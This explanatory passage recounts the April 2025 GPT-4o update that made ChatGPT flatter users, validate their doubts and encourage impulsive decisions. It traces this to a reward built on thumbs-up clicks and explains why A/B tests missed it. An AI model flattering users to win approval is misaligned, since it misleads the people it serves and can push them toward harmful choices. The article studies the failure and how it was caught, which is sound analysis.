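User reactions did more damage at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company still considered this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the effects.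 The click data therefore probably contributed to the flattery, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

The usual tests did not catch the problem. Automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to confirm this, and it released the update because the user data was positive. If users' approval is biased toward flattery, an A/B test that measures approval has the same bias as the reward, and a larger test would have reduced the random error but not the bias.

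OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and changed the model's instructions late on April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since committed to blocking releases because of testers' qualitative judgments, even when A/B results look good.
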